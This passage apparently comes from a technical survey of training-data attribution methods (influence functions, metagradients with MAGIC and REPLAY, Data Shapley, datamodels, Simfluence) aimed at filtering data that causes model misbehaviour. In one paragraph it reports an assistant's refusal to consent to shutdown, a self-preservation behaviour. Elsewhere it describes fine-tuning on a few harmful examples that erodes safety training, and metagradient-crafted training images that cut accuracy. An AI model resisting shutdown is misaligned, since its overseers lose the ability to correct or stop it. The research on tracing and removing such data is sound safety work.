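Here they measure the change in the outputs with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance built from the loss function. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. At ε = 0 the trained model is the best solution by construction, even if its training hadn't converged, so the derivation works again.

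To compare the two questions, they trained several networks to read handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each network, the table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Training continued from the trained model | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
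| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the first two columns are rough, but they are far from the third. This is a problem for filtering, because a developer who filters a dataset then trains a new model on it, and the first column matches that most closely. The problem may be smaller for fine-tuning, since every run starts from the same pretrained model. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need an accurate forecast of retraining. A filter that only ranks examples may not need one either.

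Later work has largely accepted this reading. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the modified objective as the classical fix. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the modified objective. EK-FAC's scores matched it about as well as LiSSA's did, and better than plain gradient dot products. This supports the curvature correction, but they left open how well the modified objective captures what happens in training.

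Their results on large models suggest that a content filter could miss some of the most influential training text. One of the outputs they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the top-scoring sequences shared little with the refusal except words such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared its theme. The highest-scoring one came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal is lonely and pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. A filter might be set to catch the first, but it would be unlikely to catch the second. However, the scores describe the pretrained models, while the refusal came from an assistant that had also been fine-tuned.

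Influence was spread over many training sequences. For the answers studied in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. In the scores plotted for eight answers from the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had an influence above 1, the level at which one extra copy would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Removing a few documents would therefore barely change answers like these.

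### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. In place of one trained model they consider a cloud of parameter settings around it. Settings with a low total loss are more probable, and a term of strength γ keeps the cloud close to the trained parameters:

probability of θ ∝ exp(−L(θ) − (γ/2) × (distance from θ*)²)

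Extra weight on an example makes settings that fit it well more probable. Differentiating the average of φ over the cloud with respect to that weight gives

Bayesian influence = −covariance(ℓ, φ)

Covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the model tends to misbehave more under settings that fit an example well, the example's loss has a negative covariance with misbehaviour, and its influence on misbehaviour is positive.

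For a simple bowl-shaped loss, this agrees with the classical formula. In that case, without the γ term, the cloud around the minimum is a bell curve with covariance matrix H⁻¹. In the worked example, the two parameters have a covariance of −1. B's loss changes by 2 for each unit of the second parameter, and misbehaviour changes by 1 for each unit of the first. The covariance between B's loss and misbehaviour is therefore −2, so B's influence is +2, as before. The γ term has the same effect as damping. When the loss has a more complicated shape, the covariance also depends on features that H doesn't capture.

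Kreer and colleagues sample from the cloud by starting at the trained parameters and taking small gradient steps, with random noise added and a pull back towards the start. They record the loss on every candidate and every target example as they go. Computing the covariance requires only these losses, so the target measure doesn't have to be differentiable. In principle it could be a judge's grade, although generating and grading fresh answers for every sample would be slow.

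On small image classifiers, the method's linear datamodeling scores were about as high as EK-FAC's, and both methods scored higher than TRAK and plain gradient comparison. But when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, their method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from language models, and say that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose settings such as γ.

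Sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models tested, with 400 training sequences and 18 targets, because it has no fitting stage. But every sample requires running the model on the entire pool. With the 2,000 samples used in that comparison, a pool of 6,000 candidates would take 12 million runs of the model, whereas EK-FAC, once fitted, needs one gradient per candidate. Sampling looks more attractive for small pools, or for scoring individual tokens, which Long and Paulo's masking experiment required and which sampling does with little extra computation.

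### The dispute over accuracy

Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates for deep networks are fragile and often wrong. Some researchers have responded by questioning how the estimates are tested. Basu and colleagues had themselves noticed that retraining gave noisy results on ImageNet, a large image collection. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the experiments and the procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates. Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates are accurate, but for a different quantity from the one they were being tested against.

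Neither reply settles whether the scores find the right examples in a language model's training data. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mostly answered no. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mixtures of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones, then used the scores to trace harmful answers back to the data. The mixtures largely undid the model's safety training, while harmless examples alone left it almost intact, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. When half of the data was harmful, LiSSA gave its top score to a harmful example 95% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, LiSSA's rate fell to 0.3%, and the rate for DataInf, another approximation, was 7.3%. Comparing the model's internal activations instead picked out a harmful example 97.7% of the time.

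This result is bad for a filter, which will usually be looking for a small harmful minority of the data. But Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, and in most of their tests LiSSA scored almost exactly the same as a plain gradient dot product, so its curvature correction probably had very little effect. They also make the more basic objection that a change in the parameters doesn't always produce a matching change in behaviour.

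The most careful test so far comes from Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, published in November. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and set up each test in three stages:

1. They chose something for a model to learn, such as a rule of grammar, and separated the sentences that displayed it from the rest of the corpus.
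2. They trained one model on everything and another without those sentences. For the next stage they kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They computed influence scores for the first model and checked whether the separated sentences came out on top.

Each grammar question was a pair of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared plain gradient similarity, K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients.

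The separated sentences scored higher than the rest on average, but the top ten were mixed. With the largest training set, up to 86% of the top ten showed the right pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars". The best figure was about 51% both for a rule about forming questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts about the world, it was 35%, and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. In a smaller comparison, the eigenvalue correction raised the average for grammar only from 55.9% to 56.1%.

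A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. A developer may need only a content filter when the lesson is tied to a few visible words.

The low figures don't necessarily mean that the scores were wrong, because many of the other top sentences seemed indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could help teach a model that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether top sentences had the expected property, but did not test whether removing them changed the model's behaviour. In a study they cite, William Dai and colleagues removed the most influential sentences that a grammar filter had missed, which lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

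Facts were harder to separate out. The two models started with accuracies of about 19% and 20%. Removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. Among the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some of these were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that scaling all gradients to the same length had given very short sentences too much weight.

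The most useful finding for anyone building a filter may be that, with reflexives and negation words, influence scores worked only as a comparison between the correct and incorrect versions of a sentence. Influence on the correct sentence alone was a poor guide. A score for misbehaviour probably also needs to compare a misaligned answer with an acceptable answer to the same prompt. Paulo and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted each question's average grade. Another way to make the filter's target more precise is to measure influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept.

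The study is limited because its models are small and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one only once, although chance in training can change which examples matter. In 2025, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues accounted for this chance by treating the outcome of training as a distribution of possible models. They also gave the influence-function formula a new justification. If an example's effect is traced through every training step, approximating each step as linear, the result approaches the formula as training continues, provided that the run settles into a minimum. Unlike the earlier justification, this one does not require the minimum to be unique, and completely flat directions drop out of the calculation. Real runs usually stop well before they settle into a minimum, and methods such as MAGIC avoid this problem by working back through the steps that a run actually took.

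## Differentiating through the whole training run

Influence functions use only the end of training, but the whole run is a long chain of arithmetic that can be differentiated. The result is a metagradient, the gradient of a trained model's target measure with respect to a choice made before training. If that choice is the list of example weights, each entry of the metagradient is one example's influence. This method doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, and it doesn't require inverting a curvature matrix.

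### One example's effect, step by step

In plain gradient descent, giving an example slightly more weight moves the parameters by an extra −ηg per unit of added weight at every step that uses the example, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the example's loss. Later steps alter this shift, because the gradients at the shifted parameters are slightly different. If the loss on the later data has curvature matrix H, each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix.

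Example B from the previous sections has gradient (0, 2), the learning rate is 0.1, and H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Suppose one step uses B and the rest of the run uses only the existing data.

| Steps since B | Remaining shift in the parameters |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −0.2) |
| 1 | (0.02, −0.18) |
| 2 | (0.034, −0.164) |
| 8 | (0.058, −0.111) |
| 50 | (0.013, −0.021) |

Misbehaviour rises with the first parameter, so the one-step forecast for B is 0. The effect grows to 0.058 over the next eight steps and then fades as training on other data pulls the parameters back. If B took part in every step instead, its contributions would add up to +2 in a long run, which is the value the influence function gives.

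The chain rule gives the total for any run:

influence = sum over the steps that used the example of −η (Δ · g)

Here Δ is the slope of the final target measure with respect to the parameters just after that step, so it takes the rest of the run into account. TracIn has almost the same formula, but it uses the slope of the target measure at the checkpoint itself, as if training stopped there.

Δ has to be computed backwards. After the last step it equals ∇φ, and going back one step multiplies it by that step's I − ηH. In the example this gives (1, 0), then (0.8, −0.1), then (0.65, −0.17). The dot products of these with B's gradient, times −0.1, are 0, 0.02 and 0.034, as in the table. Since Δ doesn't depend on the training example being scored, one backward pass gives scores for the whole pool. With Adam, Δ also has to cover the running averages, because they carry over from one step to the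 next.

Differentiating through more than one training step can matter in practice. In an experiment in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), a generator learned to write training text that would shrink a weight matrix in GPT-2. Its progress levelled off early when the metagradient covered only one step.

### Rerunning the run instead of storing it

The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, in reverse order. Standard software for automatic differentiation would keep every intermediate result. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), this would take terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits. Keeping only the state at the start of each step takes much less space, but still too much for a large model. With Adam, each state contains three numbers per parameter, so a model with a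 billion parameters would need 12 GB per step at 32-bit precision, or 12 TB for a run of 1,000 steps.

Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the others when it needs them. It splits the run into k segments, splits each of those into k again, and so on. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, it works like this:

1. Train the model, saving the state at the start of each 100-step segment.
2. Rerun the last segment from its saved start, saving a state every 10 steps.
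3. Rerun the last 10 steps, saving every state.
4. Carry Δ back through these 10 steps, add up each example's contributions, and delete the 10 states.
5. Do the same for the 10 steps before, and so on back to the start of the segment. Then move to the previous 100-step segment.

REPLAY never holds more than about 30 states at once, which takes 360 GB instead of 12 TB, but it runs each training step about four times, once in the original run and once at each of the three levels. In general, for a run of T steps, it stores about k × logₖ(T) states and runs each step 1 + logₖ(T) times. With k = 2, the same run would need about 20 states but would run each step 11 times. Both numbers grow slowly with the length of the run. A million steps with k = 10 would need 60 states and run each step seven times.

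The reruns recreate the original states only if training is deterministic, so the order of the data and all other random choices must stay fixed.

Differentiating a training step also takes more work than performing it. The step includes a backward pass to compute gradients, and REPLAY has to run a second backward pass over that one, which takes two to three times as many operations. Engstrom and colleagues' code also needs 32-bit precision, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training doesn't yet support this kind of calculation. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that computing one metagradient takes three to five times the computing resources needed to train the model. Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

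### Why ordinary training gives useless answers

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training recipes, the metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the run. This may happen because the backward pass multiplies Δ by a matrix at each step, so going back 1,000 steps multiplies it by 1,000 matrices. In the worked example each matrix shrinks Δ, but a matrix can also stretch it if the loss curves downwards or curves so steeply that a step overshoots. Stretching Δ by 10% a step would multiply it by about 10⁴¹ over the run, which is too large for a 32-bit number to hold. Adam adds another problem because it divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero.

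A finite metagradient can be useless too. It is the slope at the current data weights, and if a tiny change in those weights would change the slope, it doesn't help predict the effect of removing an example altogether. Engstrom and colleagues call training metasmooth if this slope changes slowly. To measure it, they pick a random change to the training data and train three models, one without the change, one with it and one with double the change. For each parameter, they check whether the second half of the change moved it in the same direction as the first half. The score is the average of these results, with more weight given to parameters that moved further, and ranges from −1 to 1.

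They used this score to compare recipes for training ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The standard recipes were not metasmooth. To make them smoother, it was crucial to place batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, before each activation function instead of after it, and to scale down the network's final outputs. Wider networks were also smoother. For models trained with Adam, they added a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update rule. The smoothest recipes were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

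A developer who makes these changes gets forecasts for the modified recipe, which may not hold for the original. One experiment suggests that much of the forecast effect carries over to a standard recipe. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images in ways meant to reduce a classifier's accuracy as much as possible. The altered images lowered accuracy from 92% to 78% under the smooth recipe and from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one.

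Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. This matters little for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom built their forecasting method, MAGIC, on REPLAY:

1. Fix the starting values, the order of the data and every other random choice, and train on the whole pool with all weights at 1.
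2. Use REPLAY to compute each example's influence on the target measure.
3. To forecast the target measure without some set of examples, add up their influences and subtract the total from the current value.

If misbehaviour is at 0.40 and three examples have influences of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005, the forecast after removing all three is 0.375. Only the third step depends on which examples are removed, so a developer can compare thousands of possible removals after computing a single metagradient.

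To test the forecasts, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the data and retrained with the same random choices. When they removed 1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, averaged over 50 test images. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B with low-rank adapters on about 300,000 instructions and forecast its loss on 32 questions from MMLU. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than chance.

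MAGIC's forecasts also had nearly the right magnitude. Those from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

The comparison puts the earlier methods at some disadvantage, because they forecast the average over many runs but were tested here on a single run. The limit that Vary and colleagues calculated for single runs could explain part of the gap on CIFAR-10, but it seems unlikely to explain why the earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. All these tests measured how well the methods forecast the loss on known answers, so they don't show that MAGIC can forecast misbehaviour in text the model writes freely.

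### Many targets from a few replays

Each use of REPLAY covers one target measure. That measure can be an average over hundreds of prompts, so a filter that tracks one misbehaviour score and one capability score needs only two replays. But a developer who wants to know which examples shaped each of 500 answers would need 500 replays.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce that number by combining targets. A backward pass that starts from the sum of two targets' gradients returns the sum of their influence scores, and the same holds for any weighted sum. They therefore run a few replays, each on a different combination of all the targets, and estimate each target's scores as the best-fitting mixture of the results. Finding that mixture takes one extra forward pass through training for each replay.

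The two methods, MAGE and SPELL, choose the combinations differently. MAGE uses the directions in which the targets' gradients at the end of training are largest, which favours targets that react strongly to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the test images accounted for over 99% of the total squared influence, so MAGE's combinations largely omit the rest. SPELL rescales the targets so that each counts about equally.

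The table gives their results for 500 targets. The error is the size of the mistakes in the influence scores relative to the scores themselves, so 0 is perfect. The correlation is the linear datamodeling score with 1% of the data removed.

| Task | Replays | MAGE error | SPELL error | MAGE correlation | SPELL correlation | Random combinations, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
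| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| TinyStories | 50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories | 100 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With all 500 replays, equivalent to running MAGIC on every target, the correlation was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. SPELL reached about half of the full correlation with a fifth of the replays. MAGE had the smallest errors, but its correlations were slightly worse than those from random combinations, because the errors depend mostly on the few targets with large influence, while the correlation gives every target equal weight.

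A developer can tell how uneven the targets are before running any replays, because the size of each target's gradient at the end of training ranked the targets by total influence almost perfectly. If only the most reactive answers matter, MAGE is the better choice.

### Removing more than a little

Like the formula in the last section, MAGIC assumes a straight-line response to changes in the weights, which becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the correlation fell as they raised the share of data removed from 1% to 20%. Chen and colleagues retested MAGIC on ten CIFAR-10 runs with a somewhat different recipe and found a correlation of 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

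On TinyStories, they found no decline: the correlation was 0.995 with 1% removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. The CIFAR-10 models were trained from scratch for 2,000 steps, whereas here they fine-tuned a pretrained model with 92 million parameters for 256 steps at a low learning rate. Its parameters probably changed so little that its response to removing data was nearly linear. This is encouraging for filtering fine-tuning data, although Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of their bad-advice data, four times the largest share removed in this test.

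The examples a filter picks also tend to resemble each other and push the model in the same direction, so errors that might cancel in a random subset can add up. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) tested this type of removal on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on people's names, by removing all 18 names containing an "x" and forecasting the loss on the name "max". A straight-line forecast was not accurate enough, but adding terms for the square and cube of the change in weight made it accurate.

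Gunn's method gets these extra terms by replacing every number in the training run with a short polynomial in a variable z. Each example's weight changes by a random amount times z, and every later step of training is computed with the polynomials. The final coefficients of z² and z³ describe how the response bends in that random direction. Combining the results from many directions gives a forecast for removing any small set of examples. Developers can choose the target measure afterwards, which would be useful if they discovered a new kind of misbehaviour after training. But the test used 500 random directions, so it took 500 training runs, each slower than an ordinary one. That is practical for microgpt but not for a large model.

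### Forecasting a different run

MAGIC's scores come from a trial run and describe that particular run, random choices included. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any forecast into two parts:

expected squared error = (forecast − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome due to chance

Most methods try to shrink the first part and cannot change the second. MAGIC fixes the random choices, so the outcome has no variance and a perfect forecast becomes possible in principle. This suits a developer who wants to know why a specific model misbehaves. It also suits filtering if the developer retrains with the same starting values and data order and sets the weights of the dropped examples to 0, which is the setup Ilyas and Engstrom tested.

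If the next run will use different random choices, the developer can average MAGIC's scores over several runs, but must compute a separate metagradient for each one. A method that forecasts only the average over runs can't be turned into a forecast for a single model.

It is hard to measure how much of an example's effect is specific to a single run, because this takes pairs of runs that are identical except for that example. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, using eight random seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they either left the batch unchanged or replaced one of its 256 rows of text with a row containing a short passage. Fifty steps later, for all eight seeds, the models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference.

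Yet changing one row moved the final parameters 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. The models trained with the changed row behaved almost the same as their unchanged counterparts, and blending the parameters of a pair hardly raised the loss. A row can therefore leave a large change in the parameters after what the model learned from it has faded. Speck and Shepard didn't compute any metagradients, but their result is a reason to average over seeds before trusting small scores for examples seen once, early in a long run.

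The data can also differ from one run to the next. Once a developer drops the worst examples or adds good ones, the old scores apply only to the previous dataset. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect for training a robot. A vision–language model proposed tasks, people demonstrated them, and MAGIC estimated how much each demonstration helped. The team then collected more demonstrations of the most helpful task and recomputed all the scores, because further demonstrations of a task help less once the dataset covers it well.

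The robot's success rate couldn't be differentiated, so the target measure was the loss on a few demonstrations from the place where the robot would work. The scores were still useful. In real-world tests where the system could propose any task, robots trained on data chosen with MAGIC did about 25% better on average than robots whose data was spread evenly over the proposed tasks.

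## Valuing examples across many possible training sets

An example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, most obviously when the set contains duplicates. Suppose a pool contains three examples. D1 and D2 are identical and teach a model to give dangerous medical advice, while E teaches a smaller fault. Training on D1, D2 or both raises misbehaviour by 0.3, and E adds 0.1, so training on the full pool raises it by 0.4.

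An example's leave-one-out effect is how much misbehaviour falls when a developer removes only that example and retrains. The effect is 0 for both D1 and D2, because when one is removed, the other still has the same effect on the model. For E it is 0.1. A filter that dropped every example with a positive leave-one-out effect would drop E but keep D1 and D2, leaving misbehaviour at 0.3, even though removing both copies would lower it by 0.3.

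Examples can also have an effect only in combination. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) imagine one example that teaches a model that Paris is in France and another that teaches it that France is in Europe. Together they may teach it that Paris is in Europe, which neither would do alone. If two examples raise misbehaviour by 0.3 only in combination, removing either one lowers it by 0.3, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0.3. Adding these effects forecasts a drop of 0.6 from removing both, but the actual drop is 0.3.

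### Averaging over orders of arrival

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members arrive one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in earnings on arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order. For the pool above, the credits are:

| Order of arrival | D1 | D2 | E |
|---|---|---|---|
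| D1, D2, E | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D1, E, D2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E, D1, D2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D2, D1, E | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D2, E, D1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E, D2, D1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The values add up to 0.4, the misbehaviour that the full pool produces. For n examples, the general formula is

value of i = (1/n) × sum over subsets S without i of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (number of such subsets of the same size as S)

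Here v(S) is the target measure after training on S.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied Shapley's formula to training data and called the method Data Shapley. They wanted the values to meet three conditions. An example that never changes the result should get 0, examples with the same effect in every training set should get equal values, and an example's value under the sum of two measures should equal the sum of its values under each. Only Shapley's formula satisfies all three, up to a constant factor, and requiring the values to add up to the total fixes that factor.

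An example's fair share of the credit can differ from the effect of removing it, though. D1 has a value of 0.15, but removing it alone changes nothing. With 100 copies instead of two, each would have a value of 0.003, and E would have the highest value in the pool. A filter that removed the highest-valued examples first would start with E, although the copies together do three times as much harm.

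Exact values also require a trained model for every subset, which means about a million models for just 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate them:

1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retraining after each, and record how much the measure changes.
3. Once the measure is close to its value for the full dataset, stop and count the remaining changes as 0.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the results.

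They tested the values on small models, with accuracy as the target measure. Checking the lowest-valued examples first found wrong labels sooner than ordering the checks by leave-one-out effect, which did about as badly as random checking on two of three models. Removing patients with low values from a set of UK Biobank medical records improved predictions of cancer.

Data Shapley values are also limited to a fixed dataset, as *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out, so a developer can't use them directly to value new candidates. Ghorbani and Zou therefore fitted a second model that predicts a patient's value from the patient's data. They used it to choose from 2,000 new patients, and adding those with the highest predicted values improved accuracy faster than adding patients at random.

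### Computing the values inside one run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by dividing up the credit for each training step separately. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, defines v(S) as the change in the target measure that the step would have produced using only the examples in S. An example's final value is the sum of its values over all steps.

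If the target measure has a constant slope during the step, an example contributes −η(∇φ · g) regardless of which other examples are present. This contribution is the same for every order of arrival, so it equals the example's Shapley value. Summing it over the run gives the step-by-step version of TracIn.

Curvature adds a term for each pair of examples. Let K be the matrix of second derivatives of the target measure. For examples i and j, the pair term is η²(gᵢ · Kgⱼ), and it goes to whichever of the two arrives second. Each arrives second in half of the orders, so each gets half of it. Adding each example's own curvature term gives

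value = −η(∇φ · g) + (η²/2) × g · K(sum of the gradients in the batch)

Examples B and C, with gradients (0, 2) and (−1, 2), show the effect on the curved capability loss from the discussion of GREATS. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first term is −0.2 for each example and the second is 0.005 × 2 × 4 = 0.04, so both values are −0.16. The two values sum to −0.32, which is exactly the true change in the loss. If B were alone in the batch, its value would be −0.18, so C's presence makes B slightly less valuable.

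On GPT-2, forecasting the change in loss at each step with the first term alone gave an error generally below 10%, and adding the second term brought it below 4%. Wang, Mittal and colleagues compute the gradient products with the same kind of shortcut as GREATS, so the first term adds almost nothing to training time, but the second roughly doubles it.

To select data, they trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection that its makers had already cleaned. About 16% of the texts had values indicating that they increased the loss on validation text. When they removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer steps. Selecting data with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

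The values also reflected connections that a keyword search would miss. For a short story about a violinist who discovers jazz, a Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting musicians ranked about 142nd by value out of some 320,000 training texts, but about 20,900th by word overlap.

However, the method averages only over orders within a step. If one copy of an example comes up early in training and another much later, the early copy can get most of the credit. Like TracIn's scores, the values don't forecast how training would have gone without an example.

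*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that the validation data must be available before training starts. This is a problem if a developer discovers a new kind of misbehaviour afterwards, though saved checkpoints would allow an approximation. As with GREATS, the shortcut doesn't extend directly to Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this limitation.

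### Fitting a regression to many training runs

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced datamodels, which learn the forecast from experiments instead of trying to assign credit fairly. (The linear datamodeling score is named after this method.) To build one, they train models on many random subsets of the data and record each model's output on one test example. They then fit a linear regression with one input per training example, 1 if the subset contains it and 0 if not. The forecast for any other subset is a constant plus the coefficients of the examples in it.

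For CIFAR-10, Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 small classifiers on random halves of the data, which takes eight A100 processors about a week. They used the same classifiers for every test image and fit a separate regression for each image. On new random halves, the forecasts correlated above 0.99 with the actual outputs, which were averaged over 100 models per subset.

The forecasts were also accurate when the removed images were not random, which is closer to what a filter does. Ilyas, Park and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, including those with the largest coefficients, and the correlation between forecast and actual changes was 0.96. For around half of the test images they examined, removing at most 250 well-chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make the classifier mislabel the test image.

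Redundancy remains a problem, because each coefficient is a fixed effect. Suppose the pool contains ten copies of D1. In a random half of the data, a given copy is the only one present in about one case in 1,000, so its coefficient is about 0.0006. The datamodel therefore forecasts a drop of 0.006 if all ten are removed, when the true drop is 0.3. With subsets of 10%, the coefficient would be about 0.12, which makes the copies easy to find but overstates their combined effect. Ilyas, Park and colleagues fitted datamodels for several subset sizes and found that each size was better at forecasting some removals and worse at others.

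In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used datamodels to select pretraining data from 217 million passages of web text. They could not train enough language models to fit the coefficients directly, so they estimated them with TRAK. They averaged each passage's coefficients over sample questions from a target task and kept the passages they predicted would lower the loss most. On each of four tasks, a model with 125 million parameters trained on the selected text did at least as well as a larger model trained on random text with ten times the computation.

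Choosing text that resembled the task, as content-based methods do, often worked no better than random selection. Some of the most useful passages looked like nonsense. Many of the passages with the worst scores for a reading-comprehension task contained questions and answers. Training on the worst-scoring passages gave worse results than training on random ones.

### Simulating a training run

Simfluence forecasts the whole course of training. For one test question, Guu and colleagues model the loss after each step as

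new loss = α × (old loss) + β

Each training example has one number that contributes to α and one that contributes to β, and each step sums these numbers over its batch. Suppose each batch contains one example, and two examples each have α = 0.5 and β = 0. Starting from a loss of 100, the first lowers it to 50 and the second to 25. Removing one example raises the final loss by 25, but removing both raises it by 75, so the simulator captures some redundancy. It can't represent the Paris example, in which two facts teach something only in combination.

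Guu and colleagues fitted these numbers to the recorded losses of 20 fine-tuning runs, used two more runs for tuning, and tested the simulator on ten others. They compared it with versions that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per example. The table shows how well the forecasts ranked the test questions by final loss when the researchers fine-tuned a small share of a 3-billion-parameter model's parameters.

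| Task | Simfluence | Fixed effects fitted to actual losses | TracIn gradient products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a plausible cause or effect | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

When they tuned every parameter of another model, Simfluence's correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.57.

A developer could use the simulator to try thousands of possible selections, each in milliseconds, and train on the one with the best forecast. Guu and colleagues tested the forecasts but not the selections. The method needs no gradients, so the target could be a judge's grade, if someone measures it repeatedly during training. But it can't score an example that no earlier run has used. Guu and colleagues suggested computing each example's numbers from its features instead. GPTfluence, the simulator in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (2024),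 does this.

### When Shapley values select badly

Choosing the examples with the best Shapley values sometimes works no better than choosing at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain why. A pool of n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 possible training sets, each with its own result, but only n Shapley values, so very different results across those training sets can produce the same values.

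They illustrate this with three data sources and a test that covers three topics equally. In the first case, each source covers one topic. In the second, sources 1 and 2 hold the same data on two topics, and source 3 covers the third.

| Training set | Score, first case | Score, second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
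| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. If a developer can use only two sources, any pair works in the first case, but sources 1 and 2 are the wrong pair in the second. The developer can't tell this from the Shapley values.

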